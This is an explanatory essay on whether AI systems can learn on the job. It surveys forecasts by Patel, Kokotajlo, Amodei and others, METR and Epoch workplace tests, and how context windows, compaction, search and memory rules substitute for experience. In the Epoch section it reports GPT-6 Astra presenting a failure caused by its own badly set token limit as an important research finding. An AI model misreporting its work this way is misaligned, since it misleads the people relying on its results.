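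Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, was mainly concerned on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn in one situation helps them less in others. He compared a model to a student who becomes an excellent competitive programmer through 10,000 hours of practice, but who would probably have a worse career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. Transformer describes Sutskever as agreeing with Patel, but his point goes further, because a model that generalises badly could update its weights after every customer and still learn little that helps with the next one.

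Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejected more of the current approach than either of them. He told Patel in September 2025 that LLMs learn to predict what a person would write, when an agent needs to predict what its actions will cause. He and his former student Khurram Javed made a related argument in 2026 on Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, an agent's knowledge is always approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it no matter how much training it had beforehand. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, so both have a commercial interest in this view.

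These diagnoses call for different remedies. A good way to update an LLM from a few corrections might satisfy Patel, but it would leave several of Karpathy's problems unsolved. Sutskever would want to know whether the lessons carried over to new situations, and Sutton would probably still object that the system had learned most of what it knew by imitating people.

### The dispute over dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, also commented under the June essay. He agreed with most of it and said his only serious disagreement was about when AI would learn flexibly on the job. Patel gave even odds that this would happen by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would happen by the end of 2028.

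Kokotajlo expected AI to become better than the best human programmers by about early 2028, roughly when Patel expected it to manage a company's taxes. Such an AI would speed up AI research, and more so as it took over more of the work. A method for learning on the job that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would then arrive in the same year as the superhuman programmer. In *AI 2027*, developers start with clumsy versions, fine-tuning a model on data from its work every week and later every day, before a more elegant method replaces them.

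Patel found this very implausible in December 2025. He argued that people had worked on the problem for most of a century, and he doubted that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve it. He compared the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume. He also thought the companies' behaviour counted against the plan, because they were teaching models to make PowerPoint slides, which isn't necessary to automate AI research.

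Patel himself expected continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning had. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, and developers were still improving it years later. He thought a company would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, rivals would copy it, and human-level learning might take another five to ten years. By 2030, he expected AI companies to have made significant progress and to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but not to have automated all knowledge work. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had guessed the opposite in June, saying the limit looked like one that would hold until somebody found a trick to remove it.

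### Patel's change of view in 2026

Patel's first change was to accept, in the June 2026 essay on data, that developers can teach models the common tasks of an analyst or accountant in advance. This training is very inefficient, but the developer can spread its cost over billions of sessions. How much of a job it covers depends on how often the work differs from anything in the training data. Patel thought this happens daily in software engineering, and he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

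In August he returned to the saxophone, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He still did not think AI could do whole jobs as well as people if it could only write notes from one session to the next. Most of his predictions were about what would follow once a model's weights changed with use:

- Safety checks before release would mean less, because the model would keep changing afterwards. Patel suggested monthly or quarterly inspections instead.
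- Customers would find it costly to change supplier. Dropping an AI that had learned the business would be like firing an employee with months of experience.
- AI companies would release their best models sooner, so as not to lose months of learning from customers.
- Separate weights would be affordable mainly for large organisations. A set of weights runs efficiently only when thousands of sessions use it at once, and a single user with personal weights might need over a hundred times as much computing power for the same work.

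The last prediction matters for estimating how many copies could work at once. If each copy needed its own weights to learn its own job, a company could run far fewer of them on the same hardware.

The larger change came in November, when Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. One reason was a report by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which found that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, mostly because it used AI for research. Another was mathematics, where AI had gone from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem within about three years. Patel argued that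 AI research suits these systems even better, because it rewards persistence and combining known ideas, and a researcher can usually measure whether a change improved a model.

This is close to the argument from Kokotajlo that Patel had dismissed eleven months earlier. But Patel had not changed his mind about the AI workers that companies can hire now. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that models are less productive because of the learning abilities they lack, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expects automated research to remove this limit along with many others. His new forecast implies that humanlike learning on the job will arrive before 2032, since an AI that matched the best experts in every field would presumably have it.

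Whether AI-run research can deliver this depends partly on whether researchers can measure learning on the job. Patel answered an objection from Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system cannot cheat. Patel proposed several measures that don't depend on a particular method, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. But a game has a score, and improvement on the job can be harder to detect. The manager of a bank branch, for example, may take months to notice that an employee's judgement has improved.

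Lambert (2026) doubts the last step for a different reason. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI experiments within a few years, which would make research much easier, but he does not expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature". If continual learning requires a new type of AI, as he argued in 2025, faster engineering might not bring it soon.

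Forecasts were still far apart at the end of November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Erdil saw around a 20% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo saw a chance above 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought it somewhat less likely than not that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027. These forecasts cover much broader abilities than learning on the job, so they are only indirect evidence about when that will arrive.

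### Disagreements about words

The disputes over notes, training and what limits AI workers are factual, and experiments can settle much of them. Kokotajlo and Patel disagreed about a date. Some of the other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts and dates, because people use the same words to mean different things.

The clearest disagreement is over whether regular retraining counts as continual learning. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that it would not, even if Anthropic collected successful Claude Code sessions and used them to train a new model every month, though this might produce very powerful coding agents. *AI 2027* treats similar updates, made weekly and then daily, as the early stages of continual learning. An employer would mainly care how soon a correction takes effect and whether it reaches the copy working in their office.

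People in this debate also define "intelligence", "AGI" and "agent" differently. Patel contrasts intelligence with the ability to improve through practice, but Greenblatt pointed out that many people count fast learning on the job as part of intelligence. Lambert thinks existing models are already AGI, while Patel reserves the term for AI that could automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before he heard Karpathy say they would take a decade. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison noted that Karpathy used "agent" to mean something close to an employee, which isn't the definition Willison prefers.

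Even researchers who specialise in continual learning disagree about what the problem is. Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems, though he agrees that people are still better at continual learning than AI.

Patel's video editor test avoids most of these difficulties, though it would still need an agreed way to measure how well the AI understands the job. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on a date earlier than 2032, but he wanted to work out the terms first.

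## Is missing experience what holds AI workers back in practice?

Dario Amodei does not think missing experience is what holds AI workers back, at least in programming. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the agent's unfamiliarity with the codebase, or the feeling that it hasn't worked at the company for a year, is not high on the list of complaints about Claude Code. Some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write any code. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase already works as an external memory, and he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his view, because if reading the codebase gives a model everything a person would need six months to learn, then the model has done that learning in its context window.

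The two claims are compatible, because Amodei's is about what a model can do when a written record exists and Patel's is about how often there is one.

They disagreed more about Patel's video editors, whose knowledge of his taste and audience is mostly in their heads. Amodei expected a future AI to collect that knowledge at the start of the job by watching the old interviews, reading what people said about them on Twitter, going through the history of edits, and questioning Patel and his staff. He thought one of the main obstacles was computer use, the ability to operate ordinary programs through the screen as a person does. On OSWorld, a test of this skill, models' scores had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in roughly 15 months. Patel thought solving computer use would not be enough. He now rated LLMs about seven out of ten at picking clips, but he still had no way to help them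 improve.

Amodei's hunch, which he gave roughly even odds, was that an AI as good as an editor with six months' experience was one to three years away. He described in-context learning as a slightly weaker and shorter-lived version of human on-the-job learning. He thought it might be enough, combined with broad training, to produce most of the economic value, and that there was a good chance developers would solve continual learning within a year or two anyway.

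Amodei's evidence about complaints is weak. Users may not mention the agent's unfamiliarity because they make up for it by writing instructions and correcting its work, or because other faults bother them more. He also runs the company that sells the product. But the exchange suggests a testable prediction. If missing experience is what holds AI workers back, they should fall furthest short of people in jobs where most of the knowledge is unwritten.

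### Four reasons an AI worker might fail

Testing the prediction requires separating missing experience from other causes of failure. There are at least four possibilities, and each should leave different evidence:

- **Missing context.** The AI lacks a fact or preference that an experienced colleague would know. Telling it should fix the problem.
- **Weak judgement.** The AI has the relevant information and still makes a poor decision, so more information helps little.
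- **Unreliable tool use.** The AI knows what to do but can't get the software to do it.
- **Slow adoption.** The AI can do the work, but the organisation has not bought it, approved it or changed its procedures to make use of it.

Missing context is the problem most closely connected with time in the job. Some judgement also comes with practice, so context and judgement are hard to separate.

A new employee also lacks context on the first day, so even when an AI clearly lacks context, that doesn't prove its inability to learn is the problem. The value of experience depends on whether the worker picks up that context over the following months. The studies cited in this debate mostly measure how well an AI does on its first attempt, so they offer only indirect evidence.

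### Outside contractors and maintainers

The most direct comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. On five real issues (requests for a fix or a change) from METR's own software, skilled contractors who had never seen the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers who look after it.

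That range rests on very little data, because METR reported contractor times for only three of the five issues:

| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 20 minutes | 113 minutes | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The only contractor with full marks worked on a slightly different version of the issue. The other two did not fully solve theirs, so their times may understate the real gap.

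The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and the maintainers' times were a poor guide. METR's formula for a model's chance of success makes the difference clear:

p = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, h is the model's time horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If β is 1, the odds of success are h divided by t. OpenAI's o1, one of the stronger models METR tested, had a horizon of about 39 minutes. For the issue in the last row, o1 would have an 89% chance of success if t is the maintainer's 5 minutes, and about a 30% chance if t is the contractor's 93 minutes.

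Models failed that issue in all 30 attempts. Thirty failures in a row would be very unlikely at a success rate of 30%, so even an estimate based on the contractor's time may overstate AI's chances on the issue, unless weaker models made many of the attempts. Yet the work, writing simple comments in ten files, sounds trivial. On another issue, models could consistently add a missing step to create a folder.

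METR's impression was that contractors and models struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools or techniques (one asked "what is bootstrapping again?"). The models knew these things but seemed to have trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. This is some of the best evidence that missing context holds AI back separately from a lack of general skill, but it is an impression from a handful of issues and concerns models from early 2025 or before.

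The result is awkward for Amodei's argument, because programming is supposed to be the job where the knowledge is written down. The maintainers may have known things that were not in the code, but the models may also have made poor use of what was there. In METR's other tests, agents often guessed how a piece of software worked and opened its documentation only after getting an error, even when the instructions had told them where to find it. Failing to look things up limits how much a written record can help, and it is closer to weak judgement than to missing context.

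Familiarity also helped people check the work. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to mark a solution, while contractors took 8. Maintainers' marks also agreed more closely with one another, with correlations of about 0.9 compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. A company whose AI agents never gain this familiarity may therefore have to keep some people who have it, because they can quickly tell whether the work is right.

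METR designed most of its other tasks to need little background knowledge, so its headline time horizons measure AI roughly against skilled outsiders. Rapid growth in these time horizons does not show that AI is catching up with insiders at the same rate.

METR suggested how longer horizons might eventually solve the problem. It chose one month of work as the threshold for its forecasts partly because new employees often finish settling in and start producing value around then. An AI that could complete a month-long task might also be able to acquire the context it needed along the way. However, every new copy would have to learn the job from scratch unless the first one saved what it had learned.

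### Experienced developers working with AI

Amodei's remarks about productivity led Patel to bring up another METR study, a randomised trial from July 2025. Its 16 developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

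The slowdown fits the idea that an AI adds least where the person already knows the work very well. METR thought the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' unwritten rules had probably contributed, but it also suspected unreliable AI output, the size of the codebases and the developers' excessive optimism about when to use AI. The main result can't separate these causes because it measures only time, and both explaining an unwritten rule to the AI and repairing its careless mistakes take time. Slow adoption can't explain the slowdown, because the developers were already using the tools.

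The trial tested early-2025 AI, and a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026 gave different results. Developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included a slowdown. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers did not submit tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

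If the improvement for returning developers is real, it probably had little to do with any AI gaining experience of their projects. The developers had better models and tools, and more practice using them. That supports Amodei's view that general progress can provide much of the benefit people expect from on-the-job learning. It is weaker evidence about whether AI could replace the developers, because in both rounds a person with years of experience supplied the context and checked the result.

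The original trial also gives reason to be careful with impressions of productivity, including Amodei's. He told Patel that the benefit within Anthropic was "really unambiguous", and estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's overall work by 15% to 20%, compared with 5% six months earlier. The developers in the trial were confident too, but they misjudged AI's effect on their productivity by nearly 40 percentage points. Amodei answered that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and can see the results in the models it releases. However, faster releases have many causes, and he did not describe a comparison with similar work done without AI.

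### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own employees' work. This work is closer than a coding test to the jobs Patel has in mind, because much of it depends on what Epoch's staff consider a good chart or an interesting finding. In a first, small test, published in February 2026 as *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do three tasks from his job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. All three attempts failed, for largely different reasons.

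In the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Ho gave it the academic paper and the original page with its documentation. It produced a working site, but some features were missing and many of the predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Code had the information it needed, so the main problem was accuracy.

The second task was to write an article about a survey of AI forecasts, using the survey data and following the style of Epoch's earlier articles. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs and made claims without justification. Ho gave it two rounds of feedback, totaling about forty comments. This fixed some problems, but new ones appeared, and he decided he would rather start from scratch. He blamed the data analysis, the graphs and Claude's lack of context about his preferences as a writer more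 than the quality of its prose. Missing context therefore played a part, but a model that introduces new mistakes while correcting old ones would need more than a better memory.

The third task was publishing an article, and the agents clearly failed because they had trouble using the tools. They had to copy a finished piece from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service, which usually takes Ho about two hours. Claude had trouble selecting all the text and copied it block by block instead. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text but made up the footnotes. A new employee who had never seen the website could probably have done the copying on the first day.

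Epoch expanded the test in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They point out that this does not mean AI can do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it.

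Some of the failures look like weak judgement. In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities. Knowing more about Epoch would hardly have helped, since any careful researcher should suspect the set-up first.

A failure in graphic design is harder to classify. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts but produced a cluttered one, while Epoch's designer made a clean one. The examples showed the house style, so in one sense the model had all the context it needed, and it may simply be bad at design. Or the designer may have learned from months of colleagues' reactions which details to leave out, which nobody had written down. That would fit the prediction about unwritten knowledge. Giving the same examples to a freelance designer who had never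 worked for Epoch could help separate the two explanations.

AI can also become good enough at a task without learning on the job. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Most of these failings again come from weak judgement, which would also hinder learning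 on the job, because a worker who can't see that a colleague's version is better will learn little from it.

Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor. This resembles METR's finding that models performed like contractors rather than maintainers, but one kind of task is not enough to establish a pattern.

Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, while Fable 5.1 scored 65% in October. The two rounds may differ in ways that affect the scores, but if they are even roughly comparable, the new model did considerably better work despite having no experience at Epoch. An employer deciding whether to wait for a newer model or for one that learns on the job would want to know how long such gains can continue.

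Epoch's tests can't show how well an AI worker would perform after six months on the job. They compare a first attempt with the standard for established employees, and they leave out the questions, corrections and second attempts through which a new employee learns. To find out how much of the gap comes from experience, Epoch would need to give the same models and a group of new employees the same long series of its tasks, with normal feedback.

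### Freelance projects, where everyone is an outsider

Freelancers often work from a brief, without having spent months at the client's company, so if lack of time in the job were the main obstacle for AI, it should do much better at freelance projects than at employees' work. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, covers freelance work ranging from architecture and 3D design to video, audio and data analysis. The main measure in the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is the share of projects in which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's.

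When the index appeared in late 2025, the best agent scored only 2.5%. Much of the rejected work was poor or incomplete. An agent that delivers half a video has a more basic problem than lacking six months' knowledge of the client. At that time, problems like this were limiting AI in these jobs before missing experience did, as Greenblatt had argued about software a few months earlier.

According to the Center for AI Safety, the newest models automate substantially more of the projects than earlier ones did. As these basic failures become rarer, missing experience should account for a larger share of the rest. One sign would be AI that matches freelancers but does worse than permanent staff on similar work. The index alone cannot show this, because its projects differ too much from those in Epoch's tests. Experience also still gives some advantage in freelance work, because some unwritten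 professional skills, such as an editor's sense of timing, are not specific to a client.

### Do companies reject AI because it doesn't learn?

Surveys of companies seem to give Patel's argument its most direct support. *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attracted wide attention by saying that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It attributed this to most of the tools being unable to retain feedback, adapt to the company's circumstances or improve over time. The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

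The 95% figure is much weaker than it sounds, because it refers to AI tools built for particular business tasks and counts organisations that never tried one. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one into use, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The sample was small, and critics objected that a few months is too short to see an effect on profits. Project NANDA also develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it had an interest in concluding that companies need more adaptive systems.

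The report does not show whether better memory would have made the failed projects succeed, because the researchers did not compare otherwise similar tools with and without it. People in the interviews complained that they had to give the tools the same context again and again, as customers would if the tools could not learn on the job. But when the researchers asked about barriers to wider use, unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first. General chatbots such as ChatGPT also had frozen weights, yet they did much better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use. Perhaps people are happy to repeat themselves to a chatbot for small tasks but not to a tool that is supposed to run part of the business.

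Slow adoption is easier to identify when the same product reaches different customers at different speeds. Amodei told Patel that individual developers and start-ups take up Claude Code many months before, for example, a large company that sells food. There, lawyers and security staff must approve it, and senior managers must justify the cost and plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. The agent is the same in both places, so its abilities cannot explain all of the delay. But a large, old company may also have more unwritten rules for the agent to miss, and we could not tell how much that matters by comparing adoption dates.

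## How far can notes, search and long contexts stand in for experience?

An agent with fixed weights can use a firm's unwritten rules only if they are in its context window. Harnesses can put them there in several ways, which differ in how much of the original experience they keep.

Suppose a bank customer writes that a hotel has charged her card twice. The agent opens a dispute, which blocks her card while she is travelling. This was a mistake, because the second charge was only a hold that the hotel placed at check-in, and the bank's practice is to ask the hotel to release it. A human employee would probably remember that the next time. An agent can keep something from the ticket in five ways:

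| Workaround | What it keeps from the ticket | How a later session gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The whole conversation | The session never ends, so the text is still in the window |
| Compaction | Perhaps a line in a summary, such as "double hotel charge, dispute opened" | The harness puts the summary at the start of the window |
| Document search | Nothing new, unless someone files the case | A search returns the bank's card policy |
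| Agent's notes | A few sentences on what went wrong | The harness loads the notes, or the agent searches them |
| Rule or skill file | An instruction for this kind of case | The agent looks up the situation and finds the instruction |

### What a long context costs

An agent with a large enough window could keep everything, but a long context takes up a lot of memory. For each token in the window, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to find what is relevant, and then draws on the matching values. Recomputing all of them for each new token would be very slow, so the software stores them in a key-value cache, whose size in bytes is

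M = 2 · L · H · d · b · T

L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values) in each layer, d the number of entries in each key or value, b the bytes per entry, and T the number of tokens. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the cache holds both keys and values.

Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, four key-value heads and 128 entries per key or value, according to vLLM's guide *Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507*. At two bytes per entry, storing the keys and values for each token takes 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes, so a million tokens take about 192.5 GB. Qwen's model card recommends about 1,000 GB of total GPU memory for a context of that length, including temporary results and the weights, which take 470 GB at two bytes each.

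Many instances can share one set of weights, but each needs its own cache for whatever it alone has experienced. In one of vLLM's examples, a single 288 GB GPU holds compressed weights and a cache with one byte per entry. The cache has room for about 1.4 million tokens, enough for one instance with a million tokens of experience or five with about 262,000 each.

Newer designs need a much smaller cache. *HySparse2* (2026) sorts the methods into four kinds, which match the terms of the formula. A designer can share or compress the heads, merge several tokens into one entry, let layers share a cache, or store each number less precisely. The Chinese company DeepSeek has combined several of these methods. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says the larger V4 model needs 10% of the previous version's cache at a million tokens. Hugging Face's article on the model, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*,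 puts its cache at roughly 2% of what a common older design would need.

By September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) had reduced the main cache to 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens. That is less than 1/200 of what Qwen3-235B needs at two bytes per entry. The model also keeps a separate cache of recent tokens, which does not grow with the context. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million now adds only about a quarter to the computation needed for each new token. DeepSeek can also save the main cache to disk and reload it later, so a long context can outlast the session that produced it.

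*Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) instead moves most of the cache off the GPU. For a small model whose weights take 7.5 GiB, the cache at a million tokens takes 137 GiB, but the GPU has to hold less than 7% of it permanently. DeepSeek's method of attending to only part of the context, which reduces the computation long contexts need, has also spread beyond DeepSeek. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists GLM-5.4, a November 2026 model that uses the method and has a million-token window.

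At Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, an employee takes in about 16,000 words in a working day, so a million-token context window would hold a little over two months of office experience. An agent fills the window much faster because it reads whole files and the full output of its tools.

Models also have trouble using everything in a very long window. Hugging Face reports that on a test of finding the right item among eight similar ones in a long conversation, DeepSeek-V4 scores above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 at a million. Models handle isolated facts more easily. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) filled Claude Sonnet 4.5's window with up to 7,000 invented facts about drugs, and it answered 99% to 100% of questions about single facts correctly. But when questions required combining two facts, it got only 6 of 19 right, even with just 500 facts in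 the window. Using experience is more like combining facts, since an employee has to connect a customer's complaint with something that happened in another case.

### What compaction loses

To measure what a summary loses, Zahn and Chana had Claude Sonnet 4.5 shorten 2,000 of their drug facts to about a thirty-seventh of the original length, then asked it about 20 of them. It answered eight correctly and replied to the other twelve that it did not have the information.

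That 60% figure comes from 20 questions in a single run and probably understates the true loss. The summary was only about 3,000 characters long, so preserving 40% of the facts would have left fewer than four characters for each. In a second test, Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of questions correctly when the text was cut to half its length and none when it was cut to a fifth. Claude Opus did much better, with 80% and 45%. At a twentieth of the length, none of the four models tested got more than 5%. The figures depend heavily on the model and the set-up, but a short summary can't preserve thousands of unrelated numbers.

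Most work experience is easier to summarise than a list of measurements. A more realistic test used a simulated software project in which 20 decisions came up over 88 turns of conversation. For example, the client had ruled out a popular database, and the program had to retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. Averaged over five runs, the model retained 91% of the decisions after one round of compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three.

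The model reported when drug facts were missing, but when project decisions were missing, it confidently followed the usual default. This is a serious problem for on-the-job learning, because much of what an experienced employee knows is where the firm departs from the default. The second and third rounds of summarizing each preserved about 70% of the remaining decisions. If that continued, an agent would have about 4% of the decisions after ten rounds, though decisions that survive several summaries may be more likely to survive the next.

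A harness can avoid much of this loss by keeping such decisions in a separate file and reloading it in full after each compaction. But the agent then has to choose which decisions to save when they first come up, before anyone knows which will matter.

### Searching the firm's documents

Search leaves most of the text outside the context window and brings in only what seems relevant. In a common form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software splits documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns the agent's query into a list of numbers, then copies the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's into the window.

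Searching stored notes works well for single facts. In Zahn and Chana's main test, this method answered every question correctly, even with 10,000 facts, more than the model's context window could hold. But when they tested it on groups of four almost identical documents that differed in one value, the search ranked the right document first only 20% of the time, no better than guessing. A bank could easily have this problem with its fee schedules for 2025 and 2026. Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact under an exact label. That found the right document every time, but in a separate test, one in five unusually worded questions failed to match a label.

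The larger problem is that a search can only find what someone has written down. The bank's card policy might explain how to open a dispute without mentioning that staff contact the hotel first.

Finding the right document is also only part of the job. The banking test that Tablan and colleagues used gives the agent about 700 policy documents to search. The best published scores are around 25%, rising only to about 40% when the designers put the critical documents in the prompt. In most of the remaining cases, the agent had the text it needed and still failed, perhaps because it misapplied a rule or handled the customer badly. A human employee would expect to get better at applying rules and handling customers with practice.

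### From one ticket to a rule

Tablan and colleagues built their system, Spark, to learn this sort of practical lesson from past cases. It would handle the hotel ticket roughly as follows:

1. After the conversation ends, the agent learns that the outcome was wrong. In one version of the experiment it also receives the correct actions, along with a comparison between these and what it did.
2. The agent writes a rule: "WHEN a customer reports two charges from a hotel and one is still pending, THEN ask the hotel to release the hold." It adds a title and a question that a later agent might search for, such as "What do I do if a hotel charged a customer twice?" It leaves out the customer's name. If the rule omits an essential detail, the software rejects it and asks for another attempt.
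3. The memory store filters out harmful or useless entries, merges duplicates, and saves the rule as text.
4. Weeks later, a different customer has the same problem. The new session starts with no knowledge of the first ticket, but the harness reminds the agent to search its memory before replying. The store returns rules ranked by relevance and by how useful agents have found them.
5. The rule takes up a few dozen tokens in the window. The model has to decide whether it fits the new case, act on it, and later rate whether it helped.

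If the agent learns only that the outcome was wrong, it saves a warning not to open a dispute in that situation, and it has to find the right action by trying something else next time.

A skill file is similar but covers a whole kind of work, such as all card disputes, and draws on many cases. Among the research systems that Tablan and colleagues review, Trace2Skill combines many labelled attempts into one document, while Voyager stores skills as programs the agent can run. A program can preserve a procedure exactly, but only for the parts of a job that software can do.

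### An experiment with 97 banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues tested whether such rules improve an agent's work by running each of 97 simulated banking tasks four times. A task succeeded only if the bank's database ended in exactly the right state. Every agent could search the policy documents. Some also had a memory that started empty and filled as they worked, based on either a pass/fail verdict on each conversation or that verdict plus a correction after each failure.

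| Model | What the agent learned from | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Nothing (no memory) | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing (no memory) | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict and correction | 39.7% | 62 |

Mistral Large, which companies can run on their own computers, succeeded 1.6 times as often as the baseline with verdicts alone and 2.6 times as often with corrections. Sampling error is unlikely to explain either gain, although the gain from verdicts could be as small as 0.8 percentage points. Sonnet 5 gained more in absolute terms, so the memory did not help only a weak model.

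The averages understate how much the agents had improved by the end, because they include the first attempt at each task. On the fourth attempt, Mistral Large with corrections solved 23 of the 97 tasks, compared with about 6 per round without memory. Sonnet 5 solved 48, compared with about 24.

Agents that had solved a task did not always solve it again. Mistral Large repeated its success on the next attempt 88% of the time when it was told only whether its answers were right, but 65% of the time when it was given corrections. The first figure may be higher because the model, when it wasn't told the answer, mostly succeeded on tasks it could already do.

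This is good evidence that an agent with fixed weights can learn from feedback when the same situations come up again. It is much weaker evidence that the agent becomes better at banking, because each task came up four times with the same right answer. The simulated customer's words varied, so the agent could not simply replay an old conversation. The first round showed no statistically significant benefit from memory, even though an agent starting one of the last tasks already had rules from most of the others. An employee who had just dealt with 90 customers would normally have learned something useful for the next one. Tablan and colleagues think memory didn't help in the first round because each task in the test depends on its own decisive rule.

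The feedback was also perfect. A real customer might thank the agent and discover a month later that the fee was wrong, and a supervisor's correction can itself be wrong. The company that ran the experiment sells this kind of memory and ran each condition only once, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the experiment with noisier feedback.

Even when both models received the correct actions after every failure, Mistral Large never solved 65 of the 97 tasks, and Sonnet 5 never solved 35. The agent may not have found the relevant rule, may not have recognised that it applied, or may have made a mistake while following it. A better memory store would help with the first problem, but the other two depend more on the model.

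### Stronger models may get more from their notes

A result Anthropic reported when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also suggests that the model matters. Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 played *Slay the Spire*, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a tower. Anthropic said that access to memory files that lasted between sessions improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, and that Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

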